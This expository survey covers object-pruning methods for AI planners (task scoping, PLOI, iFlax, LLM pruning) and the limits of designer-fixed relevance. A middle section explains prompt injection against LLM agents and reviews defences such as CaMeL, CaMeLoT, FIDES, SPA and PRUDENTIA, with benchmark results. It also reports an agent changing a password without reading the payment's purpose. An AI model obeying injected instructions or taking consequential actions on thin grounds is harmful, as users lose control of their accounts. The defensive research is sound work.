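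The method treats the goal as the precondition of an imaginary last action, "finish", which makes the fact "done" true. In outline, it then works like this:

```
keep = {done}
repeat
    discard every action that changes nothing in keep
    merge actions that change the facts in keep in the same way
    for each condition that a remaining action requires:
        if the condition is false at the start,
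        or a remaining action could change it,
            add the facts it mentions to keep
until keep stops growing
```

Suppose that the goal is to frighten the monkey, the music is already on, and the eye, hand and marker are elsewhere in the room. The program goes through three rounds:

| Round | Remaining actions | Facts it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | finish | whether the monkey is frightened |
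| 2 | finish, throw the ball | the positions of the eye, hand and marker |
| 3 | finish, throw the ball, move the eye, hand or marker | none |

In round 2, throwing the ball also requires music. The program doesn't add this fact, because the music is on at the start and neither remaining action can turn it off. Pressing the red button could, but the program has discarded that action because it changes none of the facts the program has kept.

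In round 3, the program merges two actions that move the hand north. One is an ordinary move for when the thermostat is not in the way, and the other also flicks the thermostat when it is. The program can merge them because they have the same effect on the hand. The ordinary move requires that the hand not be level with the thermostat and the other requires that it be level, so the merged action requires neither, and the program can leave the thermostat out of the problem.

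The program records the change in temperature as a side effect of the merged action. Because of side effects, the second test in the outline checks whether a remaining action could change the condition. If moving the hand could also knock the red button, the merged action would have a side effect on the music, and the program would have to keep track of the music after all.

Which facts the program can leave out depends on the starting state. If the music is off, the program adds it in round 2, and the two buttons become relevant because they change it. Both buttons work only with light. If the lights are on, the program can still leave them out, because no remaining action touches the switch. If the lights are off, it has to add them, and the switch becomes relevant too.

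*Task Scoping* calls a fact irrelevant if the optimal plans found without it are also optimal for the original problem. A fact is *trivially irrelevant* if this is true for every starting state, as with the temperature. A fact is *conditionally irrelevant* if it is irrelevant for the given starting state but may be relevant for another. When the goal is to frighten the monkey and the music is already on, the music and the lights are conditionally irrelevant.

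*Task Scoping* proves two things about the reduced problem:

- Every plan for it corresponds to a plan for the original problem, and both plans take the kept facts through the same sequence of values.
- If the original problem has a plan, the reduced problem still has an optimal one.

These guarantees depend on how the domain is described. If the description has no predicate for locked doors, the method preserves the plan that would be best if no door were locked.

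### The price of certainty

Task scoping often keeps more facts than the task needs, to be sure of preserving the best plan. Suppose forty books are in the study when someone asks the household robot for the cup. The robot needs an empty hand to pick up the cup, so the program keeps the fact hand-empty. Picking up a book also changes that fact, and requires the book to be in the room. The program therefore adds the position of every book, although no sensible plan involves moving one. STRIPS would have ignored the books because it looked for actions that achieve a required condition, whereas task scoping also keeps actions that could only hinder the plan.

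The method takes little computation because it never examines individual states. Its running time depends mainly on the number of facts multiplied by the number of grounded actions. With 1,000 facts and 10,000 actions, this product is 10 million, while the number of describable states is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Its best-known result comes from a simplified version of Minecraft with about 10¹³⁵ describable states. The introduction to *Task Scoping* reports that deleting irrelevant parts cut the time for one task from over 57 minutes to just over 3.5, which is a speed-up of about 16 times. The abstract reports a speed-up of more than 30 times. The detailed results show that the two figures belong to different tasks:

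| Task | States after scoping | Time without scoping | Time with scoping | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dye wool blue | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 168 s | 5.14 s | 33 times |
| Craft planks | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 16.0 s | 8.18 s | 2 times |
| Make a blue bed | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 3,450 s | 212 s | 16 times |

The times with scoping include the time spent scoping. The reduction in states is a poor guide to the time saved. For the bed task, scoping cut the number of states by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁷ but the time by a factor of only 16, because the planner would never have visited most of the removed states.

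The benefit was clearer in the playroom experiments. As the number of irrelevant buttons and switches increased, planning time without scoping rose from 8.4 to 38.7 seconds. With scoping, total time rose only from 6.9 to 8.5 seconds, and nearly all of that increase was in the scoping step.

Scoping also sped up planning on most problems from four competition domains, and cut the time for one satellite problem from 689 seconds to 105. However, the researchers had added irrelevant material to these problems, because the originals generally had too little of it for pruning to make much difference. On one delivery problem, scoping took longer than it saved, and the total time rose from 10.6 to 13.4 seconds. Gripper, a simple domain, contained nothing irrelevant, so scoping removed nothing and made little difference to the time.

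### Too large to ground

Task scoping needs a complete list of grounded actions before it can discard any. *MinePlanner* (Hill, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how restrictive this is. It presents 15 types of Minecraft task, such as fetching a log or building a cabin, each in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The easy versions contain only the blocks the task needs, the medium ones add some that it doesn't, and the hard ones are set in realistic surroundings, such as a small village with hundreds of irrelevant objects.

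Two planners had two hours and 250 gigabytes of memory for each of the 45 tasks. Between them they solved five, all easy versions. The hard tasks are not necessarily hard for people. One only requires the player to collect a log, which a human expert did in five steps. But its starting state contains more than 43,000 facts, and neither planner could finish grounding the problem.

Hill and colleagues couldn't use task scoping on the hard tasks, although these seem ideal for it because they contain so many irrelevant objects. Scoping would have needed the grounded actions that the planners had failed to produce. A planner that skips grounding didn't help either, because it ran out of memory on every easy version.

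Hill and colleagues applied task scoping to tasks that one of the planners could ground but not solve. It removed about 1,000 grounded actions per task on average but no objects, and planning took as long as before. The domain's description of movement probably explains much of this. To move north, the agent needs some block to stand on and no block in its way. Once the program has replaced "some block" and "no block" with the actual blocks, the conditions for every move include every block in the world, so a program that works back from the goal has to keep them all.

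### Learning which objects matter

A person asked to fetch a log from the village would ignore most of the village without first proving it irrelevant. Silver and colleagues tried to give planners a similar ability with PLOI (Planning with Learned Object Importance). They trained a neural network to score each object from 0 to 1 by how likely the task is to need it. The network takes the problem as a graph, with a point for each object and connections for relations such as "on". It runs before grounding and takes a few milliseconds.

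The program keeps the objects that score above a threshold, plus any named in the goal, and deletes every fact that mentions any other object. It gives the reduced problem to an ordinary planner and checks the resulting plan against the full description. If there is no valid plan, it lowers the threshold and tries again.

Suppose the goal is to put block B on block D, and A is on top of B. A fourth block, C, is irrelevant. The network gives C a score of 0.03 and A a much higher one. The first attempt uses only B and D. It fails because the robot can't lift B with A on top of it, and leaving out A also removed that fact. The second attempt includes A and succeeds.

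Deleting a necessary object can leave the planner with no plan, as when the object is the key to a locked door, or with a plan that doesn't work, as when it is an obstacle such as A. A program can easily catch a faulty plan by applying its steps one at a time to the full starting state. But when the planner finds no plan, there is no equally quick way to tell whether the full problem has one.

Lowering the threshold deals with both. No score is exactly zero, so the program eventually includes every object if it keeps lowering the threshold. Silver and colleagues use this to prove that their method is *complete*, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, if the planner it calls is also complete. The proof assumes unlimited time. In the worst case, the program calls the planner once for each object, and the last call is on the original problem.

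The network also needs training for each domain. Silver and colleagues used 40 small problems per domain and found out which objects each one needed by trial and error. Starting with all the objects, a program removed one at a time and put it back if the planner could no longer solve the problem. This requires many calls to the planner, so it is practical only for small problems. They then tested the network on much larger ones, with a limit of 120 seconds:

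| Domain | Time without pruning | Failures without pruning | Time with PLOI | Failures with PLOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) | 24.5 s | 0% | 0.5 s | 0% |
| Blocks world | 7.5 s | 0% | 0.6 s | 0% |
| Miconic (lifts) | 87.7 s | 6% | 21.6 s | 4% |
| Towers of Hanoi | 3.2 s | 0% | 3.4 s | 0% |
| Triangle Tireworld (driving with a risk of flat tyres) | 24.6 s | 1% | 4.4 s | 8% |
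| Simulated robot arm among about 1,000 objects | none solved | 100% | 2.1 s | 0% |

Each method's average time covers only the problems it solved. Pruning made no useful difference in the Towers of Hanoi, where every object is necessary. In Triangle Tireworld, pruning was much faster but more often failed to find a plan within the time limit, even though the method is complete in theory.

A simpler rule did as well as the network in the blocks world. It starts with the objects named in the goal, then adds those directly related to them, then the next closest, and so on. In Miconic, the rule failed on 98% of the problems. It was also slow in Ferry, a domain about carrying cars across water, because an empty ferry has no stated relation to the cars it has to carry. The trained network can still give the ferry a high score because it has learned from other problems that ferries are necessary.

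If a program scores objects separately, identical objects get the same score, so it includes either all of them or none. When a recipe needs three eggs and the kitchen has thirty identical ones, the program cannot include only three.

The completeness proof doesn't guarantee a good plan either. When Canonaco and colleagues tested PLOI on satellite problems, its plans had an average cost of 2,220, compared with 283 for plans made from the full description. The costs varied so much that a few plans with extremely high costs probably account for most of the difference. Those plans were all valid, so checking validity would not have revealed that far lower-cost ones existed.

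### Why a timeout is ambiguous

If a planner proves that a reduced problem has no plan, the program has to add something to the problem. Often, though, the planner runs out of time without finding a plan or proving that there is none. The reduced problem may lack a necessary object, in which case the planner could search forever and the program should add objects. Or it may contain everything necessary but so much else that the planner hasn't reached a plan yet, in which case the program should remove some objects.

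Du, Li and colleagues (2025) began to address this in *Fast Task Planning with Neuro-Symbolic Relaxation* with a method called Flax. They tested it in mazes where a robot has to clear a path to its destination. The robot can push any box but can pick up only light ones. Flax first prunes by learned scores, as PLOI does, but only for a short time. If that fails, it removes all the light boxes from the full maze, solves this easier version, and adds every object in the resulting rough plan to the reduced problem. Finally, it adds any box standing on a location it has kept, and the location under each box it has kept.

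Suppose the network gives a low score to a square in the only corridor. The rough plan goes through that square, so Flax puts it back. If a light box is on the square, the last step restores the box as well, and the planner can work out that the robot has to move it.

Flax solved 87% of the mazes on average, against 72% for PLOI and 58% for planning without pruning. But Flax missed about 3 to 4% of the easiest mazes, while planning without pruning solved all of them. Planning without pruning solved none of the hardest mazes, partly because Du and colleagues had sorted the mazes by how long they took to solve.

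Flax responds to a timeout by adding objects, which doesn't help if there are already too many. Its successor, iFlax, which Du, Zhan and colleagues (2026) present in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints*, tries three responses at the same time:

- *Repair* keeps the current objects and adds those from the rough plan, in case something is missing.
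- *Restart* discards the current objects and builds a new set from the goal and the rough plan, in case too many useless objects have accumulated.
- *Rollback* returns to the previous, smaller set and adds objects one at a time, in case the last batch was too large.

The program uses the first valid plan that any of the three produces and stops the others, so it doesn't have to find out what went wrong.

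iFlax also uses a new training method. PLOI and Flax learn from plans that a planner found using complete descriptions, but later have to work with descriptions distorted by their own mistakes. During iFlax's training, the planner works on problems that the network has already pruned, and the network learns from the resulting plans.

In the mazes, iFlax reduced the average failure rate from Flax's 14.0% to 2.8%. On the hardest mazes, which contain about 360 objects counting each location as an object, the rate fell from 39.3% to 6.8%. The full gain required both changes, since the three recovery steps alone reduced the average to 8.6% and the new training alone reduced it to 12.3%. iFlax also failed less often than Flax in a box-pushing puzzle (35.3% compared with 58.7%) and a delivery problem (10.9% compared with 36.9%).

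Of 21,000 maze attempts, 3,970 got stuck and went on to the recovery steps. Restart solved 2,601 of these, Rollback 781, and Repair 227. The other 361 remained unsolved. This suggests that keeping too much was a more common problem than leaving something out, although the counts show only which response finished first.

A designer still has to write the rule that makes the maze easier, and the failure rate depends on which rule they choose. On the hardest mazes, it was 6.8% with the rule that removes light boxes and 16.7% with one that removes every movable box. PLOI, which has no such rule, failed on 52.6%. Du and colleagues also note that iFlax depends on a predefined domain and doesn't guarantee an optimal plan.

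### Asking a language model what to delete

A language model already contains some information about most everyday tasks, so it needs no training on small problems from each domain. Canonaco and colleagues use this information in SPG-LLM, the pruning method from the first section. The model, GPT-5 in their tests, shortens the domain and problem files. A program then checks that the new files are correct PDDL, that the goal is unchanged, that the model has only deleted things, and that a planner can find a plan in reasonable time. That plan may still fail in the original problem, so a separate program checks it there.

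SPG-LLM greatly reduced the number of grounded actions, but its effect on the plans varied. These are averages for five of the seven domains, over the tasks that every tested method solved:

| Domain | Grounded actions, full | Grounded actions, pruned | Solving time, full | Solving time, pruned | Plan cost, full | Plan cost, pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPP (buying goods at markets) | 385,000 | 17,000 | 696 s | 28 s | 623.9 | 850.0 |
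| Zenotravel (flying passengers) | 243,000 | 48,000 | 1,154 s | 371 s | 457.0 | 493.2 |
| Satellite | 327,000 | 91,000 | 245 s | 179 s | 283.2 | 291.8 |
| Blocks world | 72,000 | 46,000 | 705 s | 396 s | 94.9 | 82.5 |
| Agricola (a farming game) | 678,000 | 146,000 | 157 s | 251 s | 7,752.1 | 7,752.5 |

Canonaco and colleagues report no times for the language model's own work, so the total saving is smaller than the table suggests.

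In one Zenotravel problem, the model deleted three people who did not need to be moved, which is plainly safe. It also deleted 13 of the 24 aircraft, five of the seven fuel levels and an action for flying faster with more fuel. The task was still possible, but having fewer aircraft and fuel levels can mean refuelling more often. In the blocks world, the model sometimes deleted the action that moves a block directly from one stack to another, since the robot can put the block on the table first. The blocks world plans still got better on average. The planner keeps looking for better plans until its time runs out, and it can search a smaller problem more thoroughly.

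Pruning also made some tasks unsolvable, so the planner solved fewer of the 175 tasks with it (139) than without it (161). In Agricola, only 8 of the 25 pruned tasks led to valid plans, while in the blocks world all 25 pruned versions were sound. Ten tasks were solvable within the limits only with pruning, so the planner solved 129 tasks both ways and pruning lost 32 that it would have solved with the full description. Trying both versions and accepting any valid plan would have solved 171.

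The model's judgement presumably depends on names such as "seafood". *Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this for a related method, in which the language model DeepSeek-R1 suggests actions or intermediate goals to a planner instead of deleting things. In a domain about stacking crates, the suggested goals raised the number of solved problems from 15 to 19 out of 22. In a domain where the names were random words, the planner solved 15 of 30 problems with or without the model's help.

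Newer models may depend less on names. When Corrêa and colleagues tested models planning alone, obscuring the names hurt DeepSeek-R1 far more than the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests didn't involve pruning, but they suggest that a stronger model could also judge relevance from the structure of the actions.

### Comparing the methods

All four methods start from a domain and a list of objects that somebody has already supplied. They differ in what else they need and what they promise:

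| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Needed besides the domain and problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task scoping | Every plan is valid, and an optimal plan survives | Grounding the whole problem first | Nothing |
| PLOI | Finds a plan if one exists, given unlimited time and a complete planner | Training for each domain, and repeated planning attempts | Small problems of the same kind to learn from |
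| iFlax | None that it will find a plan | Training for each domain, and up to three recovery attempts at once | Small problems to learn from, and hand-written rules for simplifying a problem and restoring related objects |
| SPG-LLM | None that a valid plan survives | Running a large language model on every problem | Probably names that make sense to the model |

Task scoping is the natural choice if the problem is small enough to ground and the user needs an optimal plan or proof that no plan exists. PLOI or iFlax suits a robot that repeats similar errands in the same building, because the training can be reused across many problems. A language model suits a new domain with familiar names, as long as a program checks each plan and the planner can fall back on the full description.

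*Task Scoping* suggests combining its method with learned pruning as future work. For example, a network or a language model could first delete enough objects to make a problem small enough to ground, and task scoping could then remove more. Task scoping's guarantees would apply only to the second step. If the first step had deleted the only key to the kitchen, the problem would already have no solution, and task scoping would not restore one.

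## Does restricting information make an agent predictable?

People who limit what a planner may consult often hope to make it predictable as well as fast. They may mean any of three things:

- *Repeatability*: the planner returns the same plan whenever it receives the same inputs.
- *Correctness within the model*: according to the planner's description of the world, the plan reaches the goal and breaks no rule.
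- *No surprises*: when the agent carries out the plan, it does only what people expect.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others. The household planner whose description doesn't include doors returns the same four steps every time, and they are correct according to that description, but the robot still surprises its owner by stopping outside the locked kitchen.

Restricting information most directly supports repeatability, because fewer inputs can vary. But the planning program must also be deterministic, and a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had language models write complete plans for operating a computer before seeing anything on the screen. Plans for the same task still varied widely, with an average similarity of 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.393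 for simpler tasks with a fixed set of office tools.

### A thermostat in the way

*Task Scoping* proves that its reduced planning problems are correct within the model. In the playroom example, two actions move the agent's hand north. One of them applies when the hand starts level with the thermostat, and it also raises the temperature by one step. Because temperature makes no difference to the goal, the program merged the two actions and left this side effect out of the problem it passes to the planner.

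Suppose the hand is in row 1 and has to reach row 4, and the thermostat is in row 2. The planner returns "move north" three times. In the full playroom, this happens:

| Step | Hand before | Hand after | Temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | row 1 | row 2 | unchanged |
| 2 | row 2 | row 3 | rises one step |
| 3 | row 3 | row 4 | unchanged |

If the thermostat were in row 6, the planner would get the same reduced problem and return the same three steps, but the temperature would not change. So nobody can tell from the reduced problem and the plan whether the room will get warmer. The plan is still optimal, and the hand passes through exactly the rows that the reduced problem predicts.

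Someone who still has the full description can find out what the plan changes by replaying it in that description, as the table does. This takes little computation, because the plan has only three steps and replaying it requires no search. It would be a sensible check before the agent acts, but it lists every change, so a person or another program must then decide which ones matter.

The goal doesn't mention temperature, so even a planner with the full description would have had no reason to avoid the thermostat. Pruning therefore did not cause the room to get warmer. If the user adds "the temperature is the same at the end" to the goal, the program keeps the temperature the same and no longer merges the two actions. But the user has to think of this condition beforehand, and of a similar one for anything else the agent might disturb.

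Replaying the plan doesn't reveal an effect that is missing from the full description too. Suppose the cup is full of coffee. The household domain has no predicate for spilling, so its description of a plan that leaves coffee on the rug is the same as its description of one that doesn't. Researchers including Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein study side effects that come from incomplete models.

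### Laws that nobody wrote

A description can also surprise its own author without leaving anything out. Herzig and Varzinczak (2007), in *Metatheory of actions*, divide the laws in a logical description of actions into four kinds. They illustrate them with a version of the Yale shooting problem in which the potential victim is a turkey:

| Kind of law | What it states | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
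| Static | What is true in every state | A walking turkey is alive |
| Effect | What an action brings about | Teasing the turkey makes it walk |
| Executability | When an action is possible | It is always possible to tease the turkey |
| Inexecutability | When an action is impossible | It is impossible to tease a dead turkey |

Each of the four laws looks reasonable, and they are consistent with each other, but together they imply that the turkey is immortal. If it were dead, teasing it would be both possible and impossible, so no state can contain a dead turkey. If we add the law that shooting the turkey with a loaded gun kills it, then nobody can ever fire the loaded gun. A planner using these laws would report that there is no way to kill the turkey, a result that comes from the laws in combination and not from any single one.

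Herzig and Varzinczak call a theory *modular* if it meets several conditions that prevent such surprises. The most important one concerns statements that don't mention any action, such as "the turkey is alive":

```
if  S, E, X, I ⊨ φ,  then  S ⊨ φ
```

S, E, X and I are the static, effect, executability and inexecutability laws, φ is the statement, and ⊨ means "implies". In words, if the whole theory implies a fact about every possible state, the static laws alone must imply it. The turkey theory fails because its only static law leaves open whether the turkey is alive.

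Another condition is that every implied ban on an action must follow from the static laws and the stated bans. The following two laws about coffee violate it:

- If there is sugar in the coffee, drinking it makes the drinker happy.
- If there is salt in the coffee, drinking it makes the drinker unhappy.

Neither law is about coffee that contains both sugar and salt. Drinking it would make someone both happy and unhappy, a contradiction, so the theory implies that nobody can drink it. If the designer adds that people can always drink their coffee, it follows that no cup ever contains both. A planner that applied the STRIPS update rule to these effects would instead hide the conflict, because the rule deletes facts before it adds them, so the drinker would end up happy.

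Herzig and Varzinczak give algorithms that find these implied laws, although the computation can grow exponentially with the number of laws. A person still has to decide what to do about each implied law. For the turkey, Herzig and Varzinczak suggest weakening the third law so that teasing is possible only if the turkey is alive. In another example, about an agent that moves along a line of numbers, the algorithm finds a true law that the designer forgot to write down, which is that the agent cannot be at two numbers at once.

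Modularity makes a theory easier to predict because it lets people safely ignore parts of it. Anyone who wants to know which situations the theory allows can read the static laws and skip everything about actions. However, a modular theory can still leave out relevant objects, such as doors.

### Planning before reading

Language-model agents are harder to predict because they read new text as they work. An agent that handles someone's email may follow a stranger's instructions in a message as if they came from the user, a problem known as prompt injection. One defence is for the agent to settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text.

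A well-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work:

- A *privileged* language model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. It never sees what the tools return.
- An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and calls the tools.
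- A *quarantined* language model reads untrusted text and extracts information from it. It cannot use any tools.

Suppose the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. The plan, slightly simplified from the one in *CaMeLoT*, is:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_direct_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
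```

Whatever the channel contains, the agent can only read it, look for an address and send one message with those three words. But the channel does determine the address, so the message could still go to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this information against a policy before each tool call. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses to send the message.

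Someone who reads the program knows every kind of action the agent could take, which is more than correctness within a model usually provides. They still have to notice if the plan itself is bad. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan against written rules before any tool runs. One of its rules, for an agent that handles security alerts, is that any ticket it opens must eventually be resolved or passed on to specialists:

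```
AG( create_ticket → AF( resolve_ticket or escalate_ticket ) )
```

AG means "at every point on every path through the plan", and AF means "at some point on every path". A program called a model checker examines the possible paths. If one breaks the rule, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues took a safe plan for handling an alert and made seven unsafe versions, such as one that disconnected a computer without approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the test doesn't measure how often such faults occur, but it shows how people can turn some of their expectations into rules a program can check. Other expectations depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who will have access to a shared file when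 the agent sends it, so CaMeLoT could check only 22 of 28 existing CaMeL policies before the plan ran.

### Tracking where information came from

An agent can also choose its steps one at a time if it keeps track of what has influenced them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds is untrusted. A second label records who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

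When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also read the text directly, but FIDES then treats its subsequent decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as bank transfers.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. When FIDES enforced its policies, no attack achieved a result that the policies forbid. The guarantee depends on the labels and policies being right, and it doesn't cover ordinary mistakes by the model.

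One of the banking tasks shows how an agent can obey every policy and still act on too little information. The user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the subject line of each payment because outsiders could have written it, but left the amounts and dates visible. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The benchmark counted this as a success, although the payment could have been a large bill the user meant to pay.

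*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines labels with planning in advance. It calls the planning model once per request and checks the labels through the whole plan before any tool runs. If a step is inside an "if" whose condition uses untrusted text, SPA treats the decision to take that step as untrusted. If the step requires trusted information, SPA rejects the plan and doesn't call the model again.

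SPA also stores results between requests. If a user has the agent find an invoice on Monday and on Tuesday asks it to pay that invoice, the planning model receives information that a stored invoice exists and what kind of data it contains, but not its contents. The interpreter retrieves the contents and their original labels only when it runs the plan.

### Tasks that need reading first

Some tasks need the same steps whatever the agent reads. Costa and colleagues define this precisely. Let D be the set of situations the agent might find, such as every possible state of an inbox, and let T(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task in situation d. The task is *data-independent* if at least one sequence works in every situation:

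```
⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅   (the intersection over all d in D is not empty)
```

Sending the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack is data-independent, because the agent reads the emails into a variable and sends the variable. Sending a summary is data-independent too, because a quarantined model can write it. But checking the three emails for a meeting request and adding any requested meeting to a calendar is data-dependent, because whether the agent should add an entry depends on what the emails say.

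An agent can still plan the meeting task before reading the email if its plan can include conditional branches. The privileged model can write a branch for each of the two possible courses of action because both are known in advance. A policy may still block the calendar entry because the decision to make it came from an email. Costa and colleagues suggest an exception for answers that can only be yes or no. The email then contributes only one bit to the agent's decision, which is too little to carry new instructions.

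An agent can't carry out a request like "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" unless it reads the list before deciding what to do. The list could contain almost any task, so a planner that hadn't read it would need a branch for every task that anyone might have put on it.

How often this matters depends on the kind of work. These are the shares of AgentDojo tasks in each category:

| Type of task | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
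| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-independent | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent with a quarantined model | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Foerster and colleagues found that the possibilities at each step are fairly predictable even when an agent operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, which seems harder to plan in advance because nearly every click depends on what is on the screen. For example, a browser may be open or closed, and a website may or may not display a cookie banner. Their planner writes a branch for each possibility, and a quarantined model checks the screen to determine which branch applies. The plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never runs.

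A plan like this fixes what the agent can do only in a weak sense, because it lists the clicks without determining what they do. Sending an email is the same kind of action wherever it occurs, but a click could log someone in or delete their files, depending on what is under the pointer.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how many tasks agents completed when nobody was attacking them. All the agents used the language model GPT-4o:

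| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policies enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In three of the four areas, FIDES regained much of the performance lost under the policies. In travel it did worse than the ordinary agent, largely because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With the stronger reasoning model o1, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

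SPA completed 53.0% of the AgentDojo tasks when it only planned in advance, and 29.0% when it also enforced the labels. Many ordinary tasks use outside information to decide on an important action, which the labels forbid. The labels stopped the four attacks out of 949 that had succeeded without them. That is a small gain for such a large drop in completed tasks on this benchmark, although Girrens and Wang note that its attacks barely test the dangers of stored information. They didn't test an ordinary agent, so their figures don't show how much planning in advance lowers task completion by itself.

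Nikolaou and colleagues' results imply that CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This study, too, had no ordinary agent for comparison. In 22 of the tasks, the plan passed both CaMeL's checks and CaMeLoT's but didn't do what the user wanted. On the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, Foerster and colleagues' agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen before every step.

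These comparisons may exaggerate the drawbacks of protection. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are usually between a protected agent that is never allowed to ask for permission and an unprotected one that is allowed to do anything. In practice, many agents have to ask a person before every consequential action, whereas a protected agent needs to ask only when an action would break a policy.

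Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model about the labels and policies, so that it can look for a plan that complies with them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. With GPT-5, the AgentDojo results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without asking | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total |
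| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The approval counts are averages over five runs and cover only the tasks each agent completed. PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks without asking for any approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. It did this by telling the planner more about its own restrictions, while still hiding untrusted text unless the planner chose to read it.

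Kolluri and colleagues tested the system without real users and assumed that a person would approve every request that led to a completed task. They also measured only the approvals that protect against untrusted text, but a user might still want to approve a large payment in case the model has misunderstood what they asked for. In tests with GPT-4o, the extra planning made PRUDENTIA cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as an ordinary agent with labels, though its designers had not yet tried to reduce the cost.

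## Where does relevance fixed by a designer break down?

A planner cannot consult anything its designer left out of the domain, even if, like PRUDENTIA's planning model, it can choose to read hidden text. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives a medical example of what can go wrong.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

MYCIN was a program from the 1970s that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about the patient's age and sex, the symptoms, the suspected bacteria, the likely site of the infection and laboratory test results, and recommended a course of antibiotics. On such cases it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases.

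MYCIN's vocabulary covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, possible sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but had no terms for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. The program recorded facts about the current patient but could not compare one patient's infection with another's, so McCarthy thought it would be hard to modify it to learn from experience.

If a physician entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but McCarthy pointed out that the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, explains that the damaged intestines lose fluid while the antibiotic is killing the bacteria, and that this loss is likely to be fatal.

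MYCIN could not take the fluid loss into account because it never predicted what would happen to a patient. Its rules went directly from the physician's answers to a recommended treatment. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered the effects of each treatment, but the program contained only their conclusions. For the same reason, it could not answer "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" or estimate when someone would be well enough to go home. Examining the cholera patient more thoroughly would not have improved the advice, because no rule connected losing fluid with dying.

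When a physician entered a bacterium that MYCIN had no record of, the program replied "unrecognized response". One such bacterium was *Legionella*, which causes Legionnaires' disease and which scientists came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. This reply was fairly safe, because the physician learned that the program could not help. The cholera case was more dangerous because MYCIN accepted every word the physician entered and returned an answer that looked like any other.

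### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

MYCIN lacked facts about what happens after an action. A designer can also leave out facts about what an action requires. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy described the *qualification problem*, which is that a designer cannot practically list everything that could stop an action from working.

His example is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However many conditions the designer adds, somebody can think of another, and a program that had to confirm them all could hardly ever use the boat. The robot's trip to the kitchen likewise requires an unlocked door, a charged battery, a dry floor and no sleeping dog in the corridor, among other things.

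McCarthy's answer was to write a single condition, that nothing prevents the action, and to state separately what can prevent it. For moving block x onto block y, his rule is:

```
∀x,y,s [ ∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s)
         → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s)) ]
```

If nothing prevents moving x onto y in situation s, x is on y afterwards. Other rules prevent the move if x or y isn't a block or has something on top of it. Circumscription, which he also applied to the frame problem, then adds the assumption that the only obstacles are those that follow from the program's facts.

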